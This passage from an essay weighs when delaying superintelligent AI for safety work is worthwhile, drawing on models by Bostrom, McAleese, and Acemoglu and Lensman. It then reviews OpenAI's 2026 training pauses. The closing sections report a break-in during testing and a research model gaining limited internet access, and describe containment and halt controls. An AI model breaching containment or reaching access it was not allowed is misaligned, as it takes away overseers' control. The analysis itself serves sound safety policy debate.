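| Kill everyone and prevent 80 billion future lives | 88 billion | 0.007% |

Launching early is better than waiting if the worst failure would kill a million people, even if that failure is certain. But if the failure would kill everyone, an added risk of one in 1,300 is enough to make waiting better. Counting more future people brings that threshold closer to zero.

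Engineers cannot show by testing that the true risk is so low, because they cannot safely run even one trial in which failure means extinction. They have to rely on understanding the system, which is hard to do in a hurry.

A year's delay for safety work would be worthwhile even if the work reduced the risk only slightly. In a survey that Acemoglu and Lensman cite, the median expert put the existential risk from AI at about 10 per cent. If that estimate is right and a failure would kill everyone alive, waiting a year is better as long as the work removes more than about 1/130 of the risk.

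Hardly any technology has exactly zero chance of ending the world, but this reasoning does not forbid them all, because waiting can also lead to unlimited losses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that superintelligent AI could reduce other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Suppose that a year's wait carries a 0.05 per cent chance of an extinction that AI would have prevented. The break-even rate for a failure that kills everyone alive then rises from 0.075 to 0.125 per cent, and it never falls below 0.05 per cent however many future people we count.

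When both choices could end in extinction, the decision depends mainly on which risk is greater, and the number of future lives hardly matters. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other dangers, and to increase it if the danger from AI is low.

If a careless rival would launch an equally dangerous system within the year anyway, waiting on our own might remove very little risk. But the rival's launch could kill us too, so both sides have a reason to agree to wait. In 1942 neither side had a comparable reason to stop building ships.

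### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom accepts far higher risks than these. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he thinks medicine could reduce everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching now is then better than never launching if

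(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97 per cent. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching. That comparison is relevant to a permanent ban, but the usual wartime choice was between now and somewhat later. Bostrom has a second model for that choice, in which safety work reduces the risk while people wait. On his assumptions, each person has about a one-in-40 chance of dying during a year's wait, so waiting is worthwhile only while a year of safety work reduces the risk by roughly two percentage points or more. Even on these assumptions, which strongly favour speed, launching a year earlier justifies only about two percentage points of added risk.

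If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, and people launch with a risk of nearly 19 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. If safety work halves a 20 per cent risk each year, people should wait 2.6 years, when the risk is about 3 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent, they should launch at once at either rate, because they lose more by waiting than safety work can save.

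Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the first system with human-level abilities exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for between a few months and a little over a year, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the leader would have to stop just when the prize is closest, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a hostile rival close behind keeps going instead. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

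Bostrom's results depend heavily on how people value the distant future. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by only 1 per cent of its level each year, launching at once is best in his basic model. If people also value each later year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait is 29 years. He deliberately leaves out future generations, though he accepts that a complete judgement would have to include them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom wants to protect.

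Acemoglu and Lensman come out strongly in favour of going slowly. They ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries will be unable to give the technology up. In the simplest version, an industry should adopt it when

N − O > pλη [ O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N) ],

where

- N and O are what the industry produces with the new and old technology;
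- p is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so;
- η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back;
- δ is the damage, as a multiple of the industry's output with the new technology;
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future;
- g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

The left side is the gain from adopting today, and the right side is the expected loss if disaster strikes. As years pass without a disaster, p falls and more industries should adopt. In the paper's example, p starts at 20 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40 years.

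The example assumes damage of one to five times an industry's output, a 50 per cent chance of being stuck with the technology, and a discount rate of 4 per cent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old, the formula implies that full adoption should take about 40 years and that even the safest industry should wait about 18 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. It takes longer because the damage grows along with the technology, and the last term in the formula becomes very large as g_N approaches ρ. The benefits also lie mostly in the far future, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

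Bostrom disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman largely because they count different losses from delay. In Bostrom's model, people die while they wait and never get the benefits, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman model a household that never dies, so it loses some output and enjoys the rest later.

The paper also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries adopt the technology. If harms come to light mainly through use, as the faults of the Mark 18 torpedo did, society learns less by waiting, and a limited early trial becomes more attractive. The model includes no rivals, so it supports going slowly where a government controls how fast the technology spreads, but it doesn't show what one country should do if another refuses to wait.

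### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 give some idea of the practical downsides of delay. In August, early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it was working on, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused parts of the work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

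On 18 August, after the break-in during testing, OpenAI announced that it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Axios reported that this pause would last two weeks. OpenAI later confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it tested safeguards, and released the model in early September.

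In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It did so after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributed that judgement to Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers probably waited about a month longer for an improved model.

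The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly an eighth of the average American lead over China. The country lost less than that, because other American labs kept working. In early December the best Chinese models were still some months behind. OpenAI may have lost customers to its closest competitors, but those are American companies, so that loss would not give China an advantage. But if every leading American lab stopped for 25 days four times a year, the pauses would use up nearly half of a seven-month lead.

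In return, OpenAI got better control of its models. It now trains its most advanced ones without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Like the rounded hatch corners on the Liberty ships, some of these measures would probably have taken little extra time if the company had adopted them from the start.

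OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Its pauses have so far lasted days or weeks, while many of Bostrom's scenarios call for a delay of a year or more, which no leading lab has yet accepted.
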